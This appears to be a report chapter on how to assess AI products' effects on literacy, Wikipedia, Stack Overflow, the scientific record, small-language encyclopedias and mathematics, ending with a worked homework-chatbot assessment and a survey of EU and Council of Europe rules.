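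Pia Kreijkes and colleagues gave 405 students aged 14 and 15 history passages to study and tested them three days later. Students who took notes, with or without a chatbot, understood and remembered more than those who used only the chatbot. Most students still preferred the chatbot and thought it helped more. But the trial measured how well they learned particular passages, not how well they read in general, and a student can forget a passage about the Cuban missile crisis without becoming a worse reader.

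The largest claims of benefit come from Nigeria. In a six-week after-school programme that the World Bank evaluated in 2024, secondary students practised English with a chatbot while a teacher guided them. They finished 0.24 standard deviations ahead in English of a randomly assigned control group. The control group had no extra lessons, so the result is good evidence for the programme as a whole but cannot show how much of the gain came from AI. Students might have gained as much from 12 extra sessions with a teacher and novels.

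How people use the AI may matter more than whether they have it. In a trial with 211 people by Contractor and Reyes, which *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* also describes, access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain lasted a week. The gain went mainly to people who asked for explanations. Those who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains once it was taken away. In another set of trials, with 1,222 people, AI lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mostly among those who asked for solutions instead of hints. Participants chose how to use the AI, so these patterns could partly reflect differences between diligent and hurried people. But the results for the Turkish tutor were similar, and in that study the version that withheld answers was assigned at random.

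### From an experiment to a country's score

An assessor of the homework chatbot can combine these results with figures on use in the formula for population effects. The OECD designed the PISA scale so that one standard deviation is about 100 points, so an effect of −0.42 standard deviations is a loss of about 42 points, and an effect of +0.27 is a gain of about 27.

About a fifth of students in OECD countries use AI for schoolwork almost daily, and 46% use it at least weekly to help them learn. Nobody has measured how much of the effect lasts for years and carries over from the task in the experiment to reading in general, so that number has to be a guess. If it is a quarter, and only the daily users lose anything, the national average falls by about 2 points:

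42 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 2.1

| Effect on an exposed student | Share exposed | Share that lasts and carries over | Change in the national average |
|---|---|---|---|
| −42 points | 20% | 25% | −2.1 |
| −42 points | 20% | 5% | −0.4 |
| −42 points | 46% | 50% | −9.7 |
| Half lose 42 points and half gain 27 | 46% | 25% | −0.9 |
| +27 points | 20% | 25% | +1.4 |
| +27 points | 46% | 50% | +6.2 |

The estimates range from a loss of nearly 10 points, about half a year of schooling, to a gain of 6. All of them use published effects and rates of use. They differ because assessors pick different experiments and make different guesses about which effects last.

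PISA could confirm or rule out only the most extreme of these results. Suppose a country's average has a standard error of 2.5 points in each survey, which is fairly typical, and putting two different tests on one scale adds another 1.5. The change between the surveys then has a margin of error of about 7.5 points. Scotland's average, for instance, went from 493 to 488 between 2022 and 2025, and the Scottish Government's *Programme for International Student Assessment 2025* treats that as no significant change. If a chatbot lowered a country's average reading score by 2 points, the survey would not reveal it. Even if the average fell by 10, the survey could not establish that the chatbot was responsible.

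The true effect could also lie outside the table, because feedback over six years of schooling could enlarge or shrink it. Only following students for longer can replace the guess about what lasts. Researchers could randomly choose which schools get the chatbot for a year, then test reading and writing without AI in all the schools. PISA doesn't test writing, so an education ministry could also collect essays handwritten in class each year and have markers grade them without knowing the year. The ministry would need about 1,600 essays a year, or more if it sampled whole classes, to have a good chance of detecting a drop of a tenth of a standard deviation.

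### Whether literacy is declining or only changing

Some people would object that unaided reading and writing are the wrong things to measure. When calculators became cheap, schools spent less time on long division, and few adults miss it. Perhaps the same will happen with writing first drafts. A dyslexic man who can at last send the council a clear complaint has become better at something that matters, even if he could not write it alone.

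Calculators are a good comparison, partly because researchers have studied their effects. In 1986 Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart reviewed 79 studies and found that pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching generally kept or improved their pen-and-paper skills. The exception was fourth grade, where sustained use seemed to hold back average pupils. If AI works similarly, the age at which children start using it may matter more than whether they use it, because a nine-year-old who has never written a full page has more to lose than a 16-year-old who already writes well.

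But a calculator gives the right answer to any sum entered correctly, while a chatbot's answer may be wrong or leave something out. Suppose a tenant asks for a summary of a 30-page lease, and the summary omits a clause that makes her pay for repairs. She may have to read the lease to find the omission, because a second chatbot might miss the same clause.

The skills she needs are among those in decline. OECD's *PISA findings on artificial intelligence use reading skills and learning* (2026) lists the ability to distinguish fact from opinion, deal with ambiguity and evaluate information critically. On the PISA reading test, success rates fell fastest on questions about longer texts. Between 2018 and 2022, students held up best on questions that asked them to find a single fact, a task search engines also do well.

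Some of the decline is hard to describe as a shift to a new kind of literacy. The share of students who could judge simple sentences quickly and accurately fell by about seven percentage points between 2018 and 2025, and misreading simple sentences doesn't help students, however they use AI. Much of this decline may have nothing to do with chatbots, but students now come to chatbots with weaker reading skills than earlier students had.

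Schools can teach students to check a chatbot's answers. About six in ten students in OECD countries say they have had to judge the quality of AI-generated information in a lesson. Students who had done so and often used AI to learn scored slightly higher in science than other students. Disadvantaged students were less likely to have had such lessons, so the average could hide a growing gap.

An assessor who takes the objection seriously should test students with and without AI and report the results separately. Researchers could also test checking directly by giving students a long text with an AI summary that contains a planted mistake, and measuring what share of them find it. If that share held steady over the years while unaided essays got worse, the comparison with long division would be fair. If it fell too, students would be losing a skill they need to use the chatbot safely.

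## Assessing harm to shared stores of knowledge

Criterion 11.2 names democracy and literacy and ends with "etc." Other good candidates include reference works such as Wikipedia, question-and-answer sites, and the scientific record, each of which depends on a community to add to it and correct it. Languages with few speakers belong here too, because much of what people can read in such a language online may come from one small encyclopedia.

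### Two ways to damage a store

AI can draw people away from a store. Tarkowski and Valdelli (2026), in *Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop*, a paper that Wikimedia's Swiss chapter commissioned, describe the cycle that built Wikipedia. Volunteers write articles, Google sends readers to them, and some readers become volunteers or donors. For example, a woman might look up her town, notice that the article gives the wrong year for a flood, correct it, and go on to edit other pages. AI could break this cycle in five steps:

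1. A company trains a model on the store.
2. People ask the model instead of visiting the store.
3. With fewer visitors, the store gains fewer contributors and donors.
4. Mistakes stay uncorrected, and nobody covers new subjects.
5. Later models learn from the poorer store, so their answers may get worse too.

The evidence is strongest for the first two steps. Tarkowski and Valdelli acknowledge that nobody has tried to measure precisely how much Wikipedia gained from the cycle, which makes it hard to say how much it could lose.

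AI can also fill a store with unreliable text, like the invented date that the student pasted into an online encyclopedia. This can happen while the store still has many visitors. The added text makes the store bigger, so an assessor who counts articles would mistake the damage for growth. The two problems can reinforce each other. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект загрожує Вікіпедії* (2026), which summarises an article in *The Guardian*, reports that Wikipedia's editors must spend time checking a huge amount of AI-written text. If editors leave, fewer people will check it.

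### Wikipedia's readers and editors

In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, reported that human page views were about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024. It blamed generative AI and AI search summaries, according to Pew Research Center. Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media* adds that visits had seemed steady until the Foundation got better at spotting bots that pose as people. The Foundation's chart shows revised figures only from April 2025 onward. If the earlier months still include some disguised bots, part of the 8% decline comes from the change in counting.

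The longer trend also has other causes. A former chair of the Foundation's board points out in The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, that yearly page views fell by 9% between 2016 and 2025 while the number of internet users grew by 83%. ChatGPT existed for only the last three of those years. Some of the gap is probably due to video apps and to the fact boxes that Google has shown beside its search results since 2012.

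*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) gives the best estimate of AI's own effect on Wikipedia's traffic. In May 2024, Google began showing everyone in the United States AI-written summaries above its search results. The United States supplies about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic, while Germany and France did not get the summaries by default until 2025. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan therefore compared search visits to about half a million English articles with those to the same articles in German, before and after the change.

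| | Average monthly search visits per article, December 2023 to April 2024 | May to December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4,222 | 3,559 | −15.7% |
| German | 624 | 557 | −10.8% |

English visits fell to 0.843 of their earlier level and German visits to 0.892. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.945, so the summaries reduced English search visits by about 5.5%, or roughly 100 million a month. Using French instead of German as the comparison gave a reduction of 4.8%. Attributing the whole 15.7% English decline to AI would have made its effect look almost three times as large.

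Most readers of English Wikipedia were outside the United States, and Google showed summaries for only some searches, so the effect on people who saw one was probably larger than the average across all readers. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google disputes the use of referrals as a measure. The Wikimedia Foundation (2026) calls the decline in traffic "a structural shift". According to The Signpost, the foundation aims to keep this year's drop in page views from Google below 10%.

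A fall in visits harms the encyclopedia only if contributions also fall. Suppose search engines bring 40% of an edition's visits and 1,000 people a year become regular editors. A 5% fall in search visits would then reduce total visits by 2%. If the number of new editors fell in proportion, the edition would gain 20 fewer a year. The true loss might be smaller, since someone who wants only the date of a battle was unlikely to start editing anyway.

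The numbers of people who read and edit Wikipedia also do not always change together. English Wikipedia lost more than a third of its active editors between 2007 and 2013, while its readership was growing. Aaron Halfaker and colleagues traced much of that loss to the way volunteers and their automated tools rejected newcomers' work. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study that found that, after ChatGPT's launch, articles resembling its output lost more readers than other articles did. The study found weaker evidence that people also edited those articles less.

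### Questions on Stack Overflow

*Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods* (2023) estimated that ChatGPT reduced posts on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, by 15.6% within about six months. The paper compared Stack Overflow with Russian and Chinese versions of the site and with mathematics forums, whose users had less reason or less opportunity to switch to ChatGPT.

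*The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tracked 2.27 million questions about 30 programming languages. By November 2025, people were posting about 80% fewer questions than the pre-ChatGPT trend predicted. This estimate extends a two-year trend for another three years without a comparison site, so it includes the effects of anything else that changed for programmers, such as layoffs. But the fall is so large, and fits the earlier comparison so well, that AI very likely caused much of it.

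A drop in new questions is not necessarily a loss, because the site already has answers to basic ones such as how to sort a list. Han and colleagues found that easy questions on well-documented topics disappeared fastest. Among Python questions, the share they classed as basic fell from about a third to under 7%, while the advanced share rose from 15% to 54%.

Han and colleagues conclude that the more complex knowledge persists, but their percentages are shares of a shrinking total. If the total falls from 100 questions to 20 while the advanced share rises from 15% to 54%, the number of advanced questions falls from 15 to about 11. This calculation is rough because the shares come from Python alone, while the 80% drop covers all the languages. The difficulty ratings are rough too. Four trained people all agreed on only 124 of 324 test questions, and an AI model rated the rest of the sample.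 A mechanical measure of the posted code's complexity rose by only about 5%.

If 500 programmers each get a chatbot's help with the same new bug, none of them leaves a public record of the solution. Easy questions also used to give beginners a way to start taking part. An assessor could pick software released in the past year, list its most common errors, and check how many have a working public answer. That would measure the harm more directly than counting questions.

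### Fabricated references in scientific papers

Scientific papers cite earlier work, and AI models sometimes invent these references. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers against large databases. Some references failed to match even before chatbots, because of typing errors or obscure sources, so the team counted only the increase in unmatched references above that earlier level. They estimate that four collections of papers gained 146,932 fabricated references in 2025. By August of that year, fabricated references made up 0.2% to 1.9% of all references, depending on the collection.

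Checks missed most of the fabricated references. Nearly 79% got past the moderators of a large preprint server, a site where researchers post papers before peer review. Of the suspect references in a set of biology preprints, 85% were still there in the published versions. Fabrication was more common in papers whose wording suggested AI help, which is evidence that AI is the cause.

The rise in fabricated references is much more certain than their number. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) describes a study in *The Lancet* that found 4,046 fabricated references in biomedical papers over 38 months. Zhao and colleagues estimate that one archive of biomedical papers had 8,140 in August 2025 alone. Their method counts every unexplained rise in failed matches, while the *Lancet* figure covers only references identified as fabricated. But the *Lancet* study also found that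 the problem was growing, with one in 2,828 papers affected in 2023 and one in 277 in early 2026.

Smaller audits show why automatic counts need checking. In *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), which covers research on teaching computing, manual checks confirmed only 30 of 464 suspect references. Even so, confirmed cases at the field's main conference rose from 3 to 17 in a year. Counts can also be too low. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors* (2026) found 13 fabricated references in 50 survey papers about AI, nine of them in papers from which an earlier version of the audit had extracted no references. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 affected papers at language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, most of them from 2025.

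AI-written text is far more common than fabricated references and should not count as harm by itself. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues estimated from a sudden rise in words such as "delves" that authors had used AI on at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts in 2024. Many of these authors may have been biologists improving their English. A fabricated reference is harmful because it makes a claim look supported and wastes the time of anyone who tries to look it up.

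### Encyclopedias in small languages

Small editions of Wikipedia have less to lose from falling traffic because, as Tarkowski and Valdelli note, search engines always sent most readers to the large editions. Even a widely spoken language can have a small edition. Pew Research Center reports that the Hindi Wikipedia ranks only 25th in page views, although Hindi is the world's third most spoken language.

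The greater danger is unreliable text. Jacob Judah reported in *MIT Technology Review* in 2025 that Greenlandic speakers had written almost none of the roughly 1,500 articles in the Greenlandic Wikipedia. Many were machine translations containing nonsense. The volunteer who ran the edition asked Wikimedia to close it, and Wikimedia's language committee agreed. Volunteers working in four African languages told Judah that 40% to 60% of their editions' articles were uncorrected machine translations. Those figures are informed guesses, and a better estimate would need fluent speakers to grade a random sample.

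This problem predates AI. In 2020 readers discovered that an American teenager who did not speak Scots had written more than 20,000 articles for the Scots Wikipedia, mostly in English with altered spellings. Machine translation lets far more people produce an article in minutes in a language they don't know. It can also help a fluent speaker write good articles faster, so the assessor should ask whether anyone who knows the language reads the articles before publication.

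### Training on model output

The fifth step in the cycle became famous through a 2024 *Nature* paper by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, trained a second on the first one's output, and so on. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. Rare facts disappear first, because each model produces common facts more often and the next model may never see the rare ones. The damage was much smaller when each generation's training data included a tenth of the original text.

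Later in 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed that the result depends on throwing old data away. In a simple statistical model, if each generation's output replaces the previous data, the error after *n* generations is *n* times that of the first. If the output is added to the existing data instead, the multiplier is

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²

which never exceeds about 1.64. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues were less reassuring. They found, also in a simplified setting, that even a small share of poor synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows.

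Developers now deliberately train models on model output, keeping what they can check, such as working code, and models have continued to improve. The old worry that such training would make models worse is still somewhat justified for a language like Greenlandic, which has little human writing to dilute the models' errors and few people who can filter them out.

### When the results grow and the community may shrink

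AI is rapidly adding to the shared store of mathematical knowledge. In November 2026, for example, the number theorist Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude completed a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in about six weeks, which also proved the 167-year-old Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) reports that the proof is about 17 million lines of code, which a computer has checked but mathematicians have not yet fully understood.

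The people who would do the digesting are discouraged. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions in September and early October, before that proof. Of these, 69.9% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. The survey spread through departmental emails and word of mouth, so worried people may have been more likely to answer, and its organisers call it an informal temperature check. People who say they are less likely to stay may not leave, so an assessor would also want to know how many do, compared with earlier years.

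Some of the written answers describe how the community could weaken. One person had become afraid to share unfinished work in case somebody gave the problem to an AI. Another lost several weeks to an unclear AI-generated paper that none of its human authors could explain. A third had got a first publication and a mentor by doing tedious calculations for an older student, and AI could now do those calculations. Others were pleased that they could understand papers faster, and one wrote "I just wanted to know", explaining that pushing the frontier had never been the main point.

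Mathematicians disagree about what there is to protect. Aougab (*Navigating the AI crisis*, 2026) rejects the view that mathematics flourishes as long as someone or something produces truths, because he regards mathematics as a human practice by definition. Etingof and Gerovitch (*Mathematics of the Future*, 2026) find the growth of knowledge extremely exciting but think the main challenge is to preserve and expand people's capacity to understand it. Baker (*Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, 2026) calls AI a fantastic tool but wants to protect what could be destroyed irreversibly.

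An assessor can handle this disagreement with the test for duplicate entries. The stock of proved theorems is growing while the community of mathematicians may be weakening, so they count as two receivers. A decline in the community would harm mathematicians and the people who rely on them. A proof checker confirms that a conclusion follows from its definitions, but someone still has to judge whether those definitions capture the intended question.

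How long a store of knowledge can grow without its community depends on what keeps it useful. A theorem stays proved even if nobody studies it, but an encyclopedia needs someone to notice when a town has a new mayor. The Wikipedia in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, has about six million articles, nearly all created by a single program, and very few regular editors. For such a store, a fall in the number of editors is an early warning that articles may become outdated, so the assessor should link its entries for editors and articles.

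Communities can also survive being outperformed. Computers have beaten the best chess players since the 1990s, and chess is as popular as ever. But unlike most chess players, most research mathematicians depend on universities to pay them for proving new theorems.

### What people gain

A reader who gets the right date from an AI summary benefits from the encyclopedia without visiting it, so the 100 million missing visits a month may include many people who got what they wanted sooner. Dataconomy reports that the Foundation's Marshall Miller welcomes "new ways for people to gain knowledge". The benefit to readers is immediate and easy to observe, while any harm to the articles would come later.

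Some communities gain visitors from AI. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan mention a study in which more people commented on the discussion site Reddit after Google introduced its AI summaries, possibly because the summaries often link to Reddit. If that explanation is right, a company can reduce the harm by linking prominently to its sources. AI can also improve shared stores of knowledge. Etingof and Gerovitch suggest using it to repair the mathematical literature, which contains errors that nobody has had time to find.

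### Which entries to keep

| Receiver | Indicator | Finding so far | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia's accuracy and coverage | Share of sampled claims that a source supports | Google's summaries cut English search visits by about 5% | High for visits; low that articles have got worse |
| Public answers to programming problems | Share of common errors in new software with a working public answer | Questions about 80% below trend | High that AI reduced questions; moderate that programmers are worse off |
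| The scientific record | Share of references that do not exist | Low but rising quickly | High for the rise; low for the exact rate |
| Encyclopedias in small languages | Share of articles a fluent speaker would accept | One edition closed; volunteers report many bad translations in others | Moderate |
| Mathematicians' shared understanding | How many people can explain a major new proof, and how soon | About 70% of those surveyed say they are less likely to stay | Low |

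A small language can have a separate row from its encyclopedia. Bad encyclopedia articles could discourage people from reading the language online, which could give parents less reason to pass it on. An assessor could check each step, but nobody has measured the effect on parents. The language's row would also be distinct from the one for literacy, because Greenlanders could stop using Greenlandic and still read just as well in Danish.

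Other candidates do repeat earlier entries. "An informed public" and newspapers that lose readers to AI summaries both belong with public debate, under democracy. "People's ability to check a source" is part of literacy. A graduate student in the survey let AI explain papers and found reading them harder each time. She lost a skill of her own, so she belongs with the direct users. "The quality of future models" doesn't need its own row either, because the people whom worse answers would harm are already on the list.

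## Reaching a verdict, recording it and having it checked

Once the table of findings is complete, somebody still has to decide whether the company should change the product, restrict it or leave it alone. For the homework chatbot, published research supports anything from a ten-point fall in a country's reading score to a six-point rise, so the findings alone don't settle the question. Other people can check the decision only if the assessor shows how the findings led to it.

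### Rating each effect

Four separate ratings are enough for most receivers:

- severity, or how bad the effect is for each person or institution it reaches
- scale, or how many it reaches and for how long
- reversibility, or how far anyone could undo it
- confidence, or how good the evidence is.

The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has a similar scheme for assessing what AI does to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. But its *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) uses the words differently. "Scale" means seriousness, "scope" means numbers and duration, and "severity" covers both of these and reversibility. Anyone comparing two assessments should first check how each one uses these words.

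HUDERIA also includes probability, which is different from confidence. An assessor who has asked a chatbot 5,000 test questions may know that it gives the wrong polling day 2% of the time, which is a low probability held with high confidence. For a product released last week, the same 2% might be a guess, held with low confidence.

Many companies score each factor from 1 to 5 and multiply the scores. But the scores only rank effects, so a 4 is not necessarily twice as bad as a 2, and the product can hide important differences. A chatbot that causes 300 people to lose their vote (severity 4, scale 2) and one that makes three million essays slightly duller (severity 2, scale 4) both get 8. HUDERIA leaves the choice of method open, but suggests looking for grave effects on a few people as well as slight effects on many and, for democracy, for widespread, long-lasting effects.

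Reversibility often needs two ratings, one for the people affected and one for the receiver, such as literacy. HUDERIA defines reversibility as how far the people affected could return to their earlier situation, which works well for someone who was wrongly refused a benefit. But a country's literacy rate can recover even if the people whose reading suffered do not. If a country changed its schools in 2030, its 15-year-olds might read as well as ever by 2036, while those who left school in 2029 still struggled to read a lease.

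The less reversible a harm is, the less evidence a company should need before acting. If students could regain a lost skill with a term of lessons, waiting a year for a better study does them little harm. An archive whose last staff able to read old handwriting are about to retire cannot wait for proof that it will need them, and training two successors is a small expense compared with losing the skill.

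### Setting gains against losses

Suppose that 200,000 students use the chatbot. It helps 60,000 of them understand their subjects better, but leaves 50,000 writing worse without help, and 20,000 students belong to both groups. Adding the two groups gives 110,000, which counts those 20,000 students twice. The chatbot therefore affects 90,000 students: 40,000 who only gain, 30,000 who only lose and 20,000 who do both. The assessor should report these three groups separately, because a gain for a confident student does not help a classmate who has stopped writing.

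The row for literacy should not count the same 50,000 students again, only the employers and neighbours who rely on them to write clearly.

Gains and losses also need the same baseline. A company can make its product look better by comparing its benefits with having no help at all and its harms with those of a rival chatbot. HUDERIA includes "zero questions" about whether a system's benefits outweigh its risks, and one of them is whether existing tools could solve the problem better. If students can already get free help with fractions in a school's homework room, the chatbot's benefit there is only what it adds to that help. Another is whether the effects would be fair across groups, which a total of gains and losses cannot show.

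Some effects cannot be compared in a common unit. Nobody can say how many clearer essays make up for one lost vote, and an assessor who invents a conversion rate makes a judgement look like a measurement. It is better to state the judgement in words, so that readers can see it and reject it if they disagree.

### A completed record for the homework chatbot

The company and its local figures in this record are invented. The findings on reading scores and homework marks come from real research.

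| Receiver | Finding | Severity | Scale | Reversibility | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literacy of school-leavers | Best guess a fall of 2 points in the national reading score; range from −10 to +6 | Moderate for students who let it draft everything | A fifth of students use AI for schoolwork almost daily | Good at school; poor afterwards | Low, even about the direction |
| Homework grades as evidence of ability | AI raises marks for practice work more than exam results | Moderate | Every school that counts homework towards final grades | Good, since schools can grade work done in class | Moderate |
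| First-time voters' knowledge of government | 9 of 300 test answers wrong, one of them about polling day | Serious for anyone who misses a vote | 40,000 users aged 17 or 18 | Good before polling day; none after it | Moderate on errors; low on what students believe |
| Homework rooms | 6 of 40 closed in two years, against 2 of 40 in schools without the chatbot | Serious for pupils with no other help | About 250 pupils | Moderate, if older pupils return to teach | Low, since the schools chose the chatbot themselves |

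| Entry | What the company recorded |
|---|---|
| Baseline | The same students with textbooks and search engines but no AI |
| Benefits | Explanations for students with no help at home; clearer writing for dyslexic students |
| Verdict | Continue with changes: no full drafts for under-14s, a link to the official site for every election question, and money to reopen the six rooms |
| What would change it | A trial in 150 schools. If students with the chatbot do worse in supervised writing by 0.2 standard deviations or more, the company removes drafting for everyone. If they do better by that much, under-14s get it back |
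| Disagreement | One of the five reviewers would remove drafting now |
| Owner | Ana Ruiz, head of product, who can halt a release |
| Next review | 1 September 2027, or before the chatbot can hand in work by itself |

The limit at 14 is a judgement, since the company has no trial that compares age groups. The threshold of 0.2 standard deviations, about a year's progress in reading, is a compromise. A trial that tested 25 pupils in each school could probably detect a difference of that size but not one much smaller, so a smaller harm could go unnoticed.

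The entry on what would change the verdict includes one condition for imposing a restriction and another for lifting it. Without the second, a cautious company would never learn that a restriction was pointless. The company chooses the date and threshold before it knows the result, which makes a bad result harder to explain away.

### Who can speak for a receiver that cannot speak

Some things a chatbot affects, such as a literacy rate, cannot complain about it as parents can. The law professor Christopher Stone faced the same difficulty with forests and rivers in *Should Trees Have Standing?* (1972). He proposed that courts appoint guardians for them, as courts already do for people who cannot manage their own affairs. A guardian could inspect a river, sue a polluter and spend the damages on restoring it.

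Critics doubted that a guardian could know what a forest needs. Stone answered that he could tell more surely when his lawn needed water than the US attorney general could tell whether "the United States" wanted to appeal a case. His idea has since become law in some places. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, and two people act for it, one nominated by Māori tribes with interests in the river and the other by the government. Voters in Toledo, Ohio, gave Lake Erie a right to flourish in 2019, but a federal judge struck the measure down a year later as too vague.

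Literacy could have a guardian of this kind, perhaps a national library or a literacy charity, because falling test scores show that it needs help, roughly as a dry lawn shows that it needs water. The guardian would represent everyone who relies on others being able to read. Democracy is a harder case because citizens disagree about what it needs, and any government that appoints its guardian has a stake in the next election. Such an office can also be weakened. Hungary created an ombudsman for future generations in 2008, then four years later reduced the post to a deputy's with fewer powers.

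Public participation avoids having to choose one representative. People who will live with the result know at least as well as any guardian which losses they would accept. But open consultations attract the people who care most, and AI makes fake comments easier to produce. Choosing participants by lottery helps with both problems. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly had 99 randomly selected members, who spent five weekends on the country's abortion law, and voters later approved a change to it in a referendum. For literacy, the organisers would also have to reach people who read badly, whom a 40-page consultation paper would exclude. HUDERIA recommends considering the views of people who are especially exposed to harm or have little influence over the system, and it has assessors reflect on how their own background limits whom they notice.

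Expert panels are best at estimating the size of an effect. They have no special authority on whether equal influence matters more than informed debate, and they can share a bias, as Little and Meng suspected of the experts who rate democracies. It makes sense for experts to estimate the effects, for a panel chosen by lottery to weigh them, and for a guardian to have the right to challenge the result. A small company cannot afford all this, but it could pay a literacy charity to write a one-page dissent, and it could ask 20 students, parents and teachers to read the draft verdict.

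### Whether a company can judge democracy without taking sides

Some people object that a company takes a political side as soon as it decides what harms democracy. For example, supporters of voter identification laws say the laws protect elections, while opponents say they keep poorer citizens from voting. A company that recorded a chatbot's defence of such laws as harmful would adopt one party's view. Voters did not elect the company's staff, and the company may have its own interest in who wins.

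The objection is weaker where the parties agree. Hardly anyone defends telling people the wrong polling day, inventing letters from constituents or miscounting votes. An assessor can base much of a verdict on conditions like these, many of which election law already defines.

Declining to assess would not make a company neutral either. The companies whose chatbots recommended two Dutch parties far too often could have discovered this only by checking what their chatbots recommended.

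In disputed cases, an assessor can check for double standards by swapping the parties. If a chatbot's summary of a rally would count as misleading when it favours the left, an equally selective summary that favours the right should count too. An assessor cannot use this test to decide whether voter identification laws are good for democracy. On such questions, the company should report what its product does, for example that it gives only one side's arguments in 70% of answers, and leave the judgement to readers.

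Handing the decision to a public body shifts the dispute but doesn't end it. In December 2025 the US government barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the EU's platform rules, from entering the country and accused him of promoting censorship. The objection is therefore a good reason to keep companies from having the last word on contested questions, but not a good reason for them to avoid measuring their products' effects or publishing the results.

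### What existing rules require

Five procedures come closest to requiring or guiding this kind of assessment.

| Procedure | Who must follow it | Receivers it names | Main duties or steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe AI convention | States that ratify it | Democratic processes, the rule of law, human rights | Measures to identify, reduce and monitor risks |
| HUDERIA | Nobody; it is voluntary | 17 areas, including democracy, education, culture and language | Risk analysis, consultation, impact assessment, mitigation plan, repeated review |
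| EU Digital Services Act | Designated platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Civic discourse, elections and public security, among others | Yearly risk assessment, mitigation, independent audit, published reports |
| EU AI Act, rules on systemic risk | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Society as a whole | Assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents |
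| ISO/IEC 42005 | Nobody; it is voluntary | Individuals, groups and societies | A documented impact assessment, kept up to date |

The convention is the first binding international treaty on AI, but it has not yet taken effect. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories in June 2026. Under the Council's rules, five of them, including three Council member states, must ratify the convention. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed. At the start of September 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie en de mensenrechten* listed only one ratification, the EU's, which does not count towards the three member states. The convention could therefore hardly take effect before 1 January 2027.

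Even then it may change little for companies in the EU. States can choose how to apply it to private companies. When the EU ratified, it declared that it would do so through its own AI Act and that other EU laws might contribute.

HUDERIA is an optional method meant to help with the kind of assessment the convention calls for. It is too new to have much of a record. The Council's ministers approved its lists of risk factors only in February 2026, and other parts, including the guidance on roles and the questions for stakeholders, were still to be written. Its questions about effects that build up when several similar systems operate at once suit informational receivers well, but its section on education covers access, quality and bias and does not mention how well a population reads. While the Council was still designing the method, Data & Society's *Recommendations for Incorporating Human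 Rights into AI Impact Assessments* warned that no standardised way of doing such assessments could yet be considered truly accountable. That concern still applies, because HUDERIA is voluntary and has no outside check.

The Digital Services Act has the longest record. Platforms published their first risk reports in November 2024. Civil society groups complained that the reports contained little data and little discussion of how the platforms' own recommendation systems contribute to the risks. But the duty to assess risks has had some effect. In April 2024 the European Commission opened a case against TikTok for not assessing the risk of addiction before launching an app that rewarded people for watching videos, and TikTok withdrew the rewards from the EU. That December, after Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of the country's presidential election, the Commission opened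 another case on whether TikTok had properly handled risks to the election.

The act covers a chatbot only if it counts as a platform or search engine and the Commission designates it. OpenAI reported in 2025 that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU, well over the threshold. A homework chatbot used in one country would probably never reach that threshold.

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026) reported. The Commission can now fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply with the duties on systemic risk. Developers who sign it must always assess four dangers: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation.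 The code gives democratic processes, but not literacy, as a further example to consider.

These duties apply to whoever develops the underlying model, so a company that builds a homework chatbot on someone else's model does not have them. If the chatbot also grades pupils or steers what they learn, it may count as "high-risk" under another part of the act. That part focuses on health, safety and fundamental rights. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the main high-risk duties to as late as December 2027.

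ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard published in 2025, applies to any organisation and any AI system, so the homework company could use it. It covers benefits as well as harms and treats the impact assessment as something to revise throughout a system's life. But it is only guidance, and companies rarely publish the results, so outsiders can't tell how well it works. A related standard, ISO/IEC 42001, does require an impact assessment from companies that want a certificate. The certificate shows that a company has a process, but it doesn't show that the company's chatbot leaves literacy unharmed.

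### Harm from systems that break no rule

None of the EU duties would clearly require the homework company to examine its effect on literacy. The Swedish National Board of Trade's *Collective Societal Risks* (2026), written by the trade adviser Heidi Lund, argues that EU law has gaps of this kind in general. EU law mostly covers illegal content, defective products and harm to identifiable people. Lund is worried about the effects of lawful design choices, such as how an app ranks posts. Each choice does little by itself, but once millions of people have used the app for years, these choices may change what a population knows, how it thinks and what it does.

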